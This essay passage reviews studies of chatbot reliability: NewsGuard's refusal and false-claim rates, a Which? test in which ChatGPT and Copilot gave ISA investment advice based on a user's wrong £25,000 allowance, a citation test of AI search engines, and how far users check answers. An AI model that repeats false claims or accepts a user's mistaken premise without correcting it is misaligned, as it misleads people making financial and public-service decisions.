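NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its test questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated a false claim almost doubled to 35%, which implies about 18% in 2024. The share that neither declined nor repeated the claim therefore rose from about half to 65%. When the chatbots stopped declining, they gave more correct answers as well as more false ones. NewsGuard attributes the false answers to web search, which led the chatbots to treat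 unreliable sites as credible.

In *Can you trust AI*, the British consumer organisation *Which?* tested whether chatbots notice a wrong figure that comes from the user. Testers asked how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, when the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave investment advice based on the wrong number, while Gemini, Meta's assistant and Perplexity corrected it. Any of them could presumably have stated the limit if asked directly. Decision models had the same difficulty with false image descriptions, where a model could reject a falsehood presented on its own but still follow it when it was part of a task.

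Chatbots can also have trouble identifying sources. Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They’re all bad at citing news* tested whether AI search engines could trace excerpts to the articles they came from. Some failed to identify articles from publishers that allow them access, while Perplexity Pro correctly identified the sources of nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to read. Permission to read a site therefore did not predict whether a system could name the source.

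### Do people check the answers?

These errors matter less if users verify what they read, but the evidence suggests that many won't. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, studied chatbots' answers about public services. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, it warned that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems. They either overlook signs of error or assume the system's judgement is better than their own.

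People also use these tools where errors can cost them money. Which? found that 49% of 1,029 members it surveyed use AI, and it cites Lloyds Bank research in which 37% of AI users said they used it for investment research or recommendations. Members of a consumer organisation are probably more careful than most people, so the 49% figure is weak evidence of how many people in the general public use AI.

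A checker's verdicts could make verification quicker. In *MiroEval*'s results, the average report has 47 statements, and a reader who rechecked only those not marked RIGHT would have about 12 to look up. That is manageable for an investment decision, though perhaps not for casual reading. But the reader could miss false statements that the checker had marked RIGHT, like the one about Alphabet's growth. The only way to catch those would be to recheck a few RIGHT statements too, starting with the figures that the decision depends on.
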